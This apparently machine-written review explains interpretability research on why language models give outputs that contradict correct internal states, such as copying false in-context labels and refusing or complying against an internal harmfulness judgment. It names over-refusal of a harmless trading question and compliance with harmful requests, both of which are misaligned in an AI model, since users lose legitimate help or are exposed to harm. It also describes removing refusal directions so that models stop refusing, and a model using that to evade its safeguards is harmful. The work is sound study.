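# Late-layer override of correct internal judgments in language models

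## Two cases in which a model's output departs from what it has worked out

Language models sometimes output something that contradicts information in their internal states. Two closely studied examples are models that repeat wrong labels from their prompt and chat models whose refusals don't match which requests they recognize as harmful. A *judgment* is an internal state that tracks some property of the input, such as the true label of a text or the harmfulness of a request, and that later computation can use. The term does not imply conscious belief. A *report* is what the model outputs, such as a label, an answer, a refusal, or compliance with a request. An *override* occurs when the report contradicts a judgment inside the model.

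Both examples could be explained by a *judgment-then-report architecture*, in which one part of a model forms a judgment and a separate, later part computes the report from it. The later part could then go wrong while the earlier part stays right. But the two cases may only look alike. Deciding between these possibilities depends on what "later" means, because the word can mean two different things in a transformer, the neural-network design behind mainstream language models.

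### One prompt through a transformer

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) ran the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector of 2,560 numbers. It then applies 34 *layers* in order. Each layer reads the vector at every token and adds something to it.

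The running vector at a token is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own and is simply the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have written so far. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update at token $t$ and layer $l$ as

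$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t).$$

The first added term comes from *attention heads*. At each token, a head computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of the contents of their streams, and writes the result into the current token's stream. The second added term comes from a *feed-forward block* (MLP in the formula), which transforms the contents of a single token's stream. Only attention heads carry information between tokens, so anything the model works out at "Dallas" can reach the final word "is" only through attention heads.

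In the decoding step after the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score, or *logit*. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For the Dallas prompt, "Austin" gets a probability of 92%.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a later layer can outweigh an earlier contribution without erasing it. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless another layer actively deletes it. A wrong label can therefore get the highest final score while the evidence for the right one is still in the stream, which makes an override plausible.

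### Depth and position

The computation can be pictured as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. A vector's *depth* (its row) is the number of layers that have run, and its *position* (its column) is the token it belongs to. Information moves up to later layers and right to later tokens. A head in layer 21 reads the streams of earlier tokens as they were after layer 20, so a state that first appears at layer 20 over one token can affect later tokens only from layer 21 upwards.

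Zahedi and colleagues decoded the cells of this grid into words. "Texas" is among the top five words over "Dallas" from layer 6 on. Over "is", the last word of the prompt, "Texas" first appears at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. They then ran the same question about Oakland and pasted single cells from that run into the Dallas run. Pasting the cell over the city name changed the answer at any layer up to 24, while pasting the cell over "is" changed it only from layer 25 on. The information that determines the answer is therefore over the city name until about layer 24, and over the last word afterwards.

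"Later" can thus mean a higher layer over the same token, or a token further along in the prompt. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) compares layers at the last token of the prompt, by checking what the model would answer if it stopped at layer 10, 16 or 25. Zhao and colleagues mainly compare two token positions near the end of a chat prompt. A finding that the report forms "after" the judgment could be true in one sense and give little evidence about the other.

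### Base models, chat models and the template

A *base model* has learned only to continue text. A *chat model* (or instruct model) has been trained further to carry out harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. Halawi and colleagues studied mostly base models, along with three instruction-tuned ones. Zhao and colleagues used only chat models in their main experiments.

Chat models receive the user's words inside a *template*, a fixed frame of special tokens that marks where the request starts and stops. The tokens after the request matter most here. Llama 2's chat version adds a marker that closes the instruction. Llama 3's adds a marker that ends the user's turn, then a short header that marks the start of the assistant's turn. These tokens contain none of the request, but attention heads can carry information from the whole request into the residual streams at their positions.

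The *end-of-instruction token*, written $t_\text{inst}$, is the last token of the user's request. The *end-of-prompt token*, $t_\text{post-inst}$, is the last template token before the answer, and the model computes the first word of its answer there. The model can use the entire request at both positions, and only template tokens lie between them. A judgment of harm formed at $t_\text{inst}$ must reach $t_\text{post-inst}$, directly or through the tokens between, before it can influence that first word.

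### Five techniques for looking inside

The **logit lens** applies the model's own decoding step to an intermediate layer. In the notation of Halawi and colleagues, with $n$ the last token, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix and $V$ the vocabulary,

$$[\mathrm{logit}_1^{\ell}, \ldots, \mathrm{logit}_{|V|}^{\ell}] = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell^{(n)}).$$

Setting $\ell$ to the last layer gives the model's actual prediction. Any smaller $\ell$ shows which word the model would favour if it skipped every layer above. The lens needs no training, but it finds only information that is already in the format of a next-word prediction. Zahedi and colleagues could read the state over the city token with the logit lens only from a median of layer 22. They could read it from layer 7 with the Jacobian lens, a related tool that first corrects for the average effect of the layers above. Failing to find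 something with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet worked it out.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal states to predict some property, such as harmfulness. It can show that the property is decodable at a given layer and token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that an accurate probe establishes a correlation but gives no evidence that the model uses the information. A probe may also learn the task on its own, from information that the model never combines. Halawi and colleagues therefore prefer the logit lens, because a high score on it means that the answer lies along a direction from which the model itself later decodes, which is a stronger finding than a high probe score.

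**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average, which can show whether the model's output depends on that component. If a head's output is normally far from zero, zeroing it puts the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and performance may drop for that reason alone. Ferrando and colleagues add that other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, so a small effect does not prove that the component had no role.

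**Activation interchange**, also called activation patching, replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. It can show whether the difference between the two prompts, as represented at that layer and token, is enough to change the output. The Oakland experiment used this method. Interchange stays closer to normal operation than zeroing does because the model produced the inserted vector itself, but the researcher has to build pairs of prompts that differ only in the respect being studied.

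**Steering** adds a chosen direction $v$ to the stream, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction is often the difference between the mean internal states for two groups of prompts. Steering can show that a direction can change behaviour, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model relies on that direction when nobody interferes.

A steered output is easy to misread, as another experiment by Zahedi and colleagues shows. Their model completes a question-and-answer prompt about France with "Paris", but two interventions can change the answer to "Tokyo". The first pushes the last token's stream towards the word "Tokyo". This kind of push, using the logit lens's direction for the target word, worked on at least 90% of items from layer 7 upwards. The second replaces the France component with a Japan component at the country's own token and lets the model find the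 capital. This swap, using the Jacobian lens's directions, worked for 73% of pairs at the best layer. Both change the output in the same way, but only the swap changes the information the model uses to find the answer. The same ambiguity arises when someone steers a model into refusing, because the intervention may have changed the model's judgment or may have written the refusal directly into the output.

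The Dallas prompt also shows why a reading needs to be checked with an intervention. "Texas" is readable over "Dallas" and, at higher layers, over "is". When Zahedi and colleagues swapped the state for another at the city token, the model gave the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs of US cities. The same swap at the last token did so for at most 8%. On the Dallas question, it made the model output "California", although the question asks for a capital. The state over "Dallas" therefore feeds the next step of the computation, while the equally readable state over "is" mostly does not. These results come from one small model and one prompt format per task, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that readable information is not always used. A judgment, as defined above, therefore has to pass both the reading test and the intervention test.

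### False demonstrations, and refusals that miss

Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts containing worked examples with wrong labels, followed by a new item to classify. Within a prompt, every member of a class carried the same wrong label. In their toy dataset, for example, "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" might all be labelled "sport" before the model has to classify "beet". Models shown such *false demonstrations* tend to repeat the error, yet under the logit lens the right label ranks first more often at earlier layers than at the end. Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model "knows" the right answer and "says" the wrong one. They attribute part of the effect to *false induction heads*, late attention heads that attend to the wrong labels of similar examples and raise the probability of those labels. This evidence is a difference in rates over many prompts, so it does not by itself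 show that the right answer was present and then lost on a given prompt.

In the refusal case, errors occur without being planted. Chat models sometimes comply with harmful requests, with or without a *jailbreak* (a prompt built to get around refusal), and sometimes refuse harmless ones. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money", a question about a trading strategy. Zhao and colleagues examined the internal states behind such failures at the end-of-instruction and end-of-prompt tokens. They argue that the model often represents the request's harmfulness correctly at the earlier token and then acts against that judgment at the later one. They extract a separate direction at each token, for harmfulness and refusal respectively.

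Zhao and colleagues find that refusal generally goes together with recognised harm, as one would expect from models trained to produce that pairing, so most refusals are not overrides. When a model registers a request for bomb-making instructions as harmful and refuses it, its output agrees with its judgment. An override occurs only when the model correctly registers a request as harmful but answers it, or correctly registers a request as harmless but refuses it.

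The word "contradicts" also has a slightly different meaning in the two cases. A wrong label contradicts the right one directly because both answer the same question. But a model that complies with a harmful request has not asserted that the request is harmless. Compliance conflicts with the model's judgment only given the rule, learned in training, that it should refuse harmful requests.

### Why a shared architecture would matter

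If a model's internal states keep a correct judgment when its output is wrong, someone who reads those states can learn what the model has worked out even when the output doesn't show it. Zhao and colleagues build on this possibility with a detector that uses the model's internal state to flag harmful requests before the model writes anything. Researchers can expect such detectors to work on new kinds of failure only if models generally form judgments separately from reports. If the two cases are only superficially alike, each new use of a detector needs its own evidence.

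With false demonstrations, an obvious remedy is to weaken the late stage by stopping the model early or removing the heads that copy the wrong labels. Naively applying this remedy to refusal could backfire, because the stage that turns recognised harm into a refusal also protects users when the model works properly. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed a refusal direction from the output of every component, and the model stopped refusing. Being able to read a correct judgment from a model's internal states also doesn't guarantee that its output can be repaired. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) combines probes for hazards with steering along the difference between hazards a model caught and hazards it missed, and its subtitle states that such methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations".

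## Deciding what would count as a shared architecture

A model can have a correct internal state and still give a wrong output for several reasons, one of which is a judgment-then-report architecture. Testing for this architecture requires a falsifiable claim that states what a model must have to count as an example, how much the two cases would need to have in common, and which other explanations fit the same measurements.

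### Four conditions

A model has a judgment-then-report architecture for a property, such as an item's true label or a request's harmfulness, if it meets four conditions:

1. *Formation.* An internal state tracks the property on new inputs, appears before the report (at a lower layer or an earlier token), and feeds later computation.
2. *Persistence.* The state stays correct on the very prompts where the output is wrong.
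3. *Independent change.* One intervention can change the judgment while the report stays fixed, and another can change the report while the judgment stays fixed.
4. *Ordinary use.* When nothing goes wrong, the model computes its report from the judgment.

Persistence has to hold on each prompt, because average accuracy can suggest persistence where there is none. Suppose the logit lens gives the right label on 70 of 100 prompts at layer 10 and on 40 at the end, in a task with two labels. At least 30 prompts went from right to wrong. But 70 is also the expected score if the model has worked out the label on 40 prompts and is guessing on the other 60, since about half the guesses will be right. If all 60 of those answers end up wrong, the final score is 40, even though the model has not overturned any judgment.

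If a model ordinarily computes its report from its judgment, the judgment is hard to change independently, because changing it should normally change the report too. To change only the judgment, a researcher therefore has to hold the reporting stage at its original activations or use prompts on which an override has already stopped the report from depending on the judgment.

To show that an intervention changed only a model's report and not its judgment, a researcher has to read the judgment again where the intervention could have affected it, either at a higher layer or at a later token. An intervention at layer 25 cannot affect the layer 15 state of the same token, so finding the judgment intact there doesn't show that the intervention left it unchanged.

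The late stage counts as a *reporting* stage only if it uses the internal state in ordinary operation. The state swap over "Dallas" by Zahedi and colleagues shows a case that meets this condition. A late component that outweighs a correct state without ever taking it as input does not meet it.

### How strong a claim

Two cases that both look like judgment-then-report could be related in three ways.

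- *Same components.* The same heads or feed-forward blocks do the reporting in both cases. In a model that shows both failures, removing the heads found with false demonstrations should then also disturb refusals, and by more than removing an equal number of random heads from the same layers.
- *Same organisation in different components.* Each case meets all four conditions with its own heads. Heads found in one case have no special effect in the other, but the pattern of test results is the same in both.
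- *Mere resemblance.* In both cases a readable state disagrees with the output, but at least one case fails a condition. A finding about one then gives no reason to expect anything of the other.

Evidence from other tasks shows that a model can use the same kinds of attention heads for two tasks without using the same individual heads. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2, an older model family from OpenAI. One was to complete a sentence such as "Robert gave a ring to" with the other person mentioned earlier, and the other was to name the colour of one object from a list. In the medium-sized model, 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%) served both tasks. In larger versions, the overlap among each task's top ten heads fell to five and then to none. Yet even in the largest, several of the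 top heads for each task were "mover heads", which attend to a candidate word and copy it towards the output. Counting shared heads in that model would suggest two unrelated mechanisms, even though the heads' functions suggest a common organisation. Merullo and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, and it covers only heads that write directly to the output.

Behaviour alone can't show whether an architecture is shared. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) makes this point about contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to reuse material from the prompt. The tendency is general, but a separate set of heads could produce it for each kind of relation. The paper found that the head sets differ between relations but contain a common core, which transfers from one relation to another.

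Testing for the same components is also difficult in practice, because the studies of the two cases mostly used different kinds of model, and a head's number in one model doesn't identify a matching head in an unrelated one. The test would require producing both failures in a single model.

### Three rival explanations

The first rival is *parallel competition*, in which two routes run side by side, each adds its own score to the output, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. Neither route carries the other's result. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes several distinct mechanisms in factual recall, each insufficient alone, whose contributions add up to the correct answer. Routes can also favour different answers. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identifies individual heads that consistently push towards a memorised capital city or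 towards one given in the prompt, and *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes errors with balanced parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tracked such a contest layer by layer. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which sets recall of "Apple" against copying of "Google". They selected 10,000 prompts built on facts that the small version of GPT-2 completes correctly without the false statement. When the false statement was included, the model favored the copied word over the correct one on 96% of them. At the last token, the average scores of both words rose from below 1 to about 15 across the model's 12 layers, and the copied word scored higher after the fifth. This pattern doesn't require a separate stage that turns an internal judgment into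 an answer.

The routes partly overlapped, though. The most active heads all attended to the false word, whichever answer they favoured, and those that favoured the true answer worked by lowering the false one's score. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reproduced this in the same model. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that such heads may suppress copying in general, in which case they would also work against a *true* statement in the prompt. A head can help the model give the right answer without carrying any information about which answer is right, so the existence of such a head is not evidence of a judgment.

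On another view, the later layers *infer a different task*. The wrong labels in Halawi and colleagues' false demonstrations are consistent within a prompt, so a model could infer a rule from them, such as that vegetables count as "sport". The early layers would then hold the usual answer, the late layers would apply the new rule, and the output would be correct for the inferred task. Something similar could happen with refusals if a model treats a harmful request as an exercise in fiction.

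This explanation is compatible with a reporting stage that reads the judgment, but under it the report doesn't contradict the judgment. If the model applies a new rule to a correct judgment, it is relabeling the judgment rather than overriding it. Random wrong labels can test this explanation. They leave no consistent rule to infer, so the errors should largely disappear if the explanation is right. Copying should also weaken, because the examples no longer agree, so the size of the drop in errors matters.

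The third possibility is *gradual assembly*, in which the early layers produce only provisional predictions rather than a judgment. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes each transformer layer as making an incremental update to a running prediction of the next word, and these predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final one. With false demonstrations, an early prediction might be right only because the layers that take in the demonstrations have not run yet. An early reading of harm might reflect one alarming word, before the rest of the sentence has had its effect. In both cases, the model has not yet settled on a judgment that a later stage could override.

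### A flip without a reporting stage

A flip from a right early answer to a wrong final one establishes little on its own, as a made-up example shows. A model has ten layers and two possible labels, both starting with a score of 0. One route adds 2 to the correct label at layer 3. Another route copies the false label used in the demonstrations and adds 3 to it at layer 8. The logit lens shows the correct label ahead by 2 to 0 from layer 3, with a probability of 88%, and behind by 2 to 3 from layer 8, with a probability of 27%. The answer has flipped, although no stage has taken any judgment as input.

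A serial model can give the same readings. Its early stage also adds 2 to the correct label at layer 3. Its late stage detects which label the early stage favours, then adds 3 to that label after correct demonstrations and 3 to the other label after false ones. Unlike the first model, this one forms a judgment and then outputs the opposite label after false demonstrations.

| Measurement after false demonstrations | Parallel routes (correct : false) | Serial reporter (correct : false) |
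|---|---|---|
| Logit lens after layer 3 | 2 : 0 | 2 : 0 |
| Logit lens after layer 8 | 2 : 3 | 2 : 3 |
| Remove the late component | 2 : 0 | 2 : 0 |
| Remove the early component | 0 : 3 | 0 : 0 |
| Make the early component favour the false label | 0 : 5 | 3 : 2 |

Researchers can distinguish the two models only by changing the early component. If they make it favour the false label, the parallel model gives that label by a wider margin, while the serial model switches to the correct one. The lens does not distinguish the models, and neither does removing the late component, which restores the right answer in both. A successful repair is therefore not evidence of a reporting stage either.

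The same manipulation works after correct demonstrations, which makes it the test for ordinary use. Both models start at 5 to 0. Reversing the early component does not change the parallel model's answer, which still wins 3 to 2 because the copying route supports it. The serial model's answer flips, to 0 to 5.

In a real model, a head that copies the labels of similar examples has to find those examples first, so it may use the item's class without using information about which label fits that class. Replacing the whole early state would then change the output even in a parallel design. A clean test has to change the evidence for the label without changing the information the head uses to find similar examples.

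The table below sets out what each explanation predicts. Its first four rows concern prompts with a wrong output.

| Test | Judgment-then-report | Parallel competition | Different task | Gradual assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode each layer with a lens | Right answer early, wrong answer late, if the judgment is in next-word format | The same flip if the right route writes first; otherwise none | Usual answer early, then the answer under the new rule | Drift, with no stable early answer |
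| Probe late layers for the judged property | Still correct | Still correct | Still correct, and not in conflict with the output | Weakens as the answer changes |
| Remove the late component | Right answer returns if the judgment has its own path to the output; otherwise no clear answer | Right answer returns | Usual answer returns | Small gains from many layers |
| Change the early state | Report changes | Report stays wrong while the other route dominates | Report changes as the new rule dictates | Effect varies smoothly with the layer |
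| Change the early state on an ordinary prompt | Report follows | Report follows only if this route outweighs the other | Report follows | Effect varies smoothly with the layer |
| Take any consistent rule out of the misleading context | Errors can persist | Errors can persist | Errors largely disappear | No firm prediction |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. A model might assemble its judgment gradually and still pass it to a distinct reporting stage, or it might have a reporting stage that competes with a route around it. The tests are therefore better evidence about particular links in a particular model than about which explanation is correct overall.

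### When a lens misreads early layers

The logit lens skips the remaining layers, so its reading is off whenever their average contribution isn't zero. Belrose and colleagues measured the error in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021. At most layers, the lens's average word probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average final probabilities of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word at more than half the layers was often the input word.

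Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, adds a learned correction for each layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ compensates for differences in how layers encode the same information, and the vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the remaining layers usually add. Belrose and colleagues fitted both to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. This training doesn't use a task's true labels, so the lens has less opportunity than an ordinary probe to learn the task by itself.

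They used this tool to repeat the false-demonstration experiment on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens is unusable. On SICK, a dataset about how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, accuracy after false demonstrations peaked at 40–45% at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. The peak is modest, but because it appears with this tool too, the early advantage is unlikely to be an artefact of the cruder logit lens.

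The tuned lens learns from ordinary text which final prediction usually follows from a given state, so it may give the correct answer early because similar states usually lead to it, even if the model has not yet worked anything out. Belrose and colleagues partly address this bias by removing directions from the model's state. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. But no lens, however accurate, can distinguish the two models in the toy example, because it reads only the running total.

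### Probes that can fit anything

A probe can reach perfect accuracy even on random labels. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes to tell 24 questions on topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party from 24 matched controls, and they scored 100% in all nine models tested. Frank then shuffled the labels and retrained the probes. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they still scored 100% from layer 3 on. Each internal state in that model is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a flat boundary can divide 48 points in that many dimensions into almost any two groups.

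Testing the probe on prompts it has not seen exposes the problem. Probes trained on shuffled labels then scored about 50%, while those trained on real labels scored 73–100% across eight models. In a stricter control, Frank trained the probe on five topics, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested it on questions about a sixth. A probe that had only memorised topic words should fail this test, but his scored 93.8–100%. Those figures come from each model's best layer, which Frank chose after seeing the results. For GLM-4-9B, the score drops from 94.8% to 78.8% when averaged over a band of layers fixed in advance. Some held-out topics also contain only two prompts.

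Frank (2026) applies the same control in *How Alignment Routes*, a search for the heads that turn detected content into refusal. For the cases here, the control means testing a harmfulness probe on a kind of harm absent from its training data, and a label probe on unfamiliar subject matter. Passing this test shows only that the model encodes the information. For example, a probe can detect political sensitivity in Yi-1.5-9B, another of the models Frank examined in *Detection Is Cheap*, but the model never refused a political question in English.

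### Interventions that do too much

Zero-ablation can shift a head's output much further than changing the prompt does. Suppose the output along some direction averages 5 and varies between 4 and 6 depending on the prompt. The information is in that variation, which is at most 1 from the average, but zeroing shifts the output by about 5. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls the zero point arbitrary for this reason. It recommends replacing the output with its average or with the output from another prompt (resampling), which removes what varies and keeps what is constant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers resampling probably the most principled choice.

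If a supposed reporting head matters only under zero-ablation, the evidence for it is weak. The researcher should also remove random sets of components of the same size and kind, because removing any large group does some damage.

It is unclear whether steering along a direction changes the model's judgment or only makes words like "sorry" more likely. As controls for removing his political direction, Frank removed directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction. None of these changed refusal rates by more than 8.3 percentage points, whereas removing the political direction eliminated refusals. Removing a broader direction, drawn from eight topics, reduced refusals by only about 4 points in Qwen3-8B. The controls rule out the explanation that any disturbance stops refusals, but removing the political direction could still be affecting the output words directly.

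To tell whether an intervention changes a model's judgment or only its refusal words, the researcher has to separate the judgment from its usual wording. One way is to steer the model's judgment of harmfulness, then ask a question for which the same judgment calls for different words. If the answer changes in the right direction, the intervention has affected more than the vocabulary of refusal. Another way is to steer directly along the unembedding directions of the refusal words, with equal strength, and check whether the effects are the same.

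An intervention can also damage the factual content of a response. When Frank removed the political direction from Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but got the event or date wrong in 72% of its responses, for instance by replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. The experiment therefore can't count as changing the report while everything before it stays fixed.

### Heads that serve every task

Merullo and colleagues found an overlap of 78% in GPT-2 Medium. How strongly this supports a common mechanism depends on how much unrelated tasks overlap, and they checked two. In a task about which years can follow a given year, 4 of 18 components (22%) also belonged to the colour task's circuit. In a task about naming capital cities, 4 of 16 (25%) did. The 78% overlap is well above both.

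They also intervened on the colour task, where the model was right only 49.6% of the time. Three heads that suppress wrong names in the name task were active there but unfocused. Forcing these heads and one other to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%, and the mover heads downstream reacted as expected from the name-task circuit. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap alone, because the two tasks could have used the same heads for different purposes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that a head reused across tasks often produces distinct outputs in each.

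In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the important components for six tasks in five models, then removed each task's components and measured the damage to all six. On average, removing a task's own components hurt it only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With a different method of finding the components, the gap was 5.4 points. Most of the shared components were feed-forward blocks that many tasks seem to need. In Llama-3.2-3B, these blocks made up 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text token. Two unrelated tasks can therefore share most of their components without sharing an algorithm, so shared components alone don't establish a shared architecture.

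The choice of method also adds noise. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the share of components in either set that belongs to both. The two methods' sets for the *same* task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's sets for *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. Researchers who compare false demonstrations with refusal would have to find the heads for both with the same method and include several unrelated tasks as a baseline. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests the overlap between sycophancy and lying against chance, which rules out coincidence but not the possibility that the shared components are useful for many tasks.

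The form of the answer can also create overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions that when two tasks both end in "yes" or "no", the components they share may process the evidence or only the answer. Copied labels and refusals normally use different words, which lessens this problem, but it returns if a researcher turns both cases into yes-or-no questions to make them easier to compare.

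## Finding the overturned answer and the heads responsible: false demonstrations

The claim that a model can work out the right label and then output a wrong one comes from Halawi and colleagues (ICLR 2024). They studied why language models repeat mistakes from their prompts, and at what depth in the network those mistakes override the correct answer. This required pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the worked examples are labeled correctly. Such pairs are easy to build from ordinary classification datasets, which include the true label for every item.

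### Prompts with consistently wrong labels

Each prompt contains up to 40 worked examples and then one new item. In the simplest format for SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, each example pairs a line such as "Well-rounded tribute" with the answer "Positive" or "Negative". The correct version of a prompt keeps every true label. The *permuted* version swaps all the labels by one rule, so positive reviews are labeled "Negative" and negative reviews "Positive". In tasks with more than two labels, each class gets another class's label. Halawi and colleagues also tried *half-permuted* prompts, in which half the examples have swapped labels, and *random* prompts, in which the labels follow no rule.

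They used 14 datasets. Three are for classifying a text's sentiment and three for classifying its topic. Two are for judging whether a pair of sentences means the same thing, and two for judging how one sentence bears on the truth of another. The last four, which the paper groups as hate-speech detection, cover hateful posts and opinions on atheism and feminism. They also used two toy tasks. One was *Unnatural*, the sorting of vegetables, sports and animals described earlier, and the other was a version of SST-2 with "A" and "B" as its labels.

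The 11 models came from several open families, including Pythia and Llama 2. The most detailed results are for three base models released between 2019 and 2022: GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

The main measure is the *accuracy gap*, accuracy after correct demonstrations minus accuracy after wrong ones. It grows with the number of demonstrations. As the share of wrong labels in a prompt rises through 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, GPT-J's accuracy falls smoothly from its level with all-correct labels toward its level with all-wrong labels, with no sign of a threshold at which the model switches to the wrong labels.

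Accuracy here means *calibrated* accuracy. Models often favour one label word whatever the item, and calibration corrects for this before counting answers. Suppose a layer gives "Positive" a probability of 90% for every good review and 70% for every bad one. It ranks "Positive" first each time and so gets half the reviews right, although its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. With calibration, it would score 100%. A good calibrated score at an early layer therefore means that the layer's scores distinguish good reviews from bad ones, but the right word can still rank below the wrong one. Without calibration, GPT-J's early layers drop to baseline on some datasets, although stopping early still frequently beats running the whole model.

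### The layer at which accuracy diverges

Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer, once with correct demonstrations and once with permuted ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy is similar in both cases until layers 13 to 14 and then diverges. They call this point the *critical layer*. After it, accuracy with permuted demonstrations declines, which they call *overthinking* because the model would have done better had it stopped sooner.

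On SST-2, GPT-J scores 84.7% after layer 16 with correct demonstrations and 63.0% with permuted ones. At the output, it scores 86.7% and 33.6%, respectively. If the permuted demonstrations only confused the model, it would score about 50% on this two-label task, so 33.6% means that GPT-J is following the false labels. The drop from 63.0% implies that at least 29 of every 100 reviews went from right to wrong between layer 16 and the output.

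Most other datasets show an effect in the same direction. With wrong demonstrations, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 beats the full model on 15 of 16 datasets, counting the two toy tasks. Stopping GPT2-XL after layer 30 or GPT-NeoX after layer 32 does so on 12 of 16. These counts don't measure the size of the improvement, which matters a great deal for GPT-NeoX, as the next comparison shows. Halawi and colleagues also note that in GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX the full model never beats the best earlier layer on any dataset. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the best of several dozen noisy readings will often beat the last one by luck.

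The gap opens at about the depth where the models begin to give the permitted label words much probability. Before that, the lens compares the scores of words that the models are not yet close to outputting.

### Removing late layers, late heads or late feed-forward blocks

Stopping a model early switches off everything above the chosen layer, so it can't show which kind of component lowers accuracy. Halawi and colleagues therefore compared three interventions. They zeroed all the late layers (the same as reading the logit lens at the last remaining layer), only the late attention heads, or only the late feed-forward blocks. The late layers were those after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average calibrated accuracy over the 14 datasets, in per cent, and the gap in percentage points.

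| Model | Removed | Correct labels | Permuted labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Nothing | 65.5 | 37.4 | 28.1 |
| | Late layers | 64.0 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| | Late heads | 64.5 | 47.6 | 16.9 |
| | Late feed-forward blocks | 65.8 | 38.0 | 27.9 |
| GPT2-XL | Nothing | 54.2 | 42.0 | 12.2 |
| | Late layers | 53.7 | 44.6 | 9.1 |
| | Late heads | 54.1 | 46.1 | 8.0 |
| | Late feed-forward blocks | 52.5 | 42.9 | 9.6 |
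| GPT-NeoX | Nothing | 61.7 | 45.2 | 16.5 |
| | Late layers | 62.2 | 46.1 | 16.1 |
| | Late heads | 60.9 | 44.4 | 16.4 |
| | Late feed-forward blocks | 56.8 | 44.8 | 12.0 |

In GPT-J, removing the late layers cuts the accuracy gap between correct and permuted demonstrations by 42%, from 28.1 to 16.3 points. Most of this comes from a 10.3-point rise in accuracy after permuted demonstrations, while accuracy after correct ones falls by 1.5 points. Removing only the late attention heads cuts the gap by 40%, and removing only the late feed-forward blocks has almost no effect. Halawi and colleagues conclude that late attention heads are responsible for overthinking and that feed-forward blocks are not.

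The other two models support that conclusion less well. In GPT2-XL, removing the late heads cuts the gap by 35%, but removing the late feed-forward blocks also cuts it by 22%. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, removing the late layers or the late heads makes no real difference. Removing its late feed-forward blocks reduces the gap to 12.0 points, but that figure is misleading because accuracy after correct demonstrations on DBPedia, a topic dataset, falls from 90.4% to 0%. This drop lowers the average for correct labels by about 6 points, which shrinks the gap without improving accuracy after false demonstrations.

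Even in GPT-J, accuracy after permuted demonstrations is only 47.7% at the cut, layer 16. Random guessing would average roughly 37% on these datasets, which have between two and 14 labels, so the full model's 37.4% is no better than guessing and the early reading is about 11 points better. The early reading is still 16 points less accurate than the same layer's reading after correct demonstrations, partly because layer 16 is a little above the critical layer and the false labels have already had some effect. The "correct early answer" is therefore an average tendency. The early reading is wrong on about half the items, so the model does not hold a correct answer to every item for the late layers to overturn.

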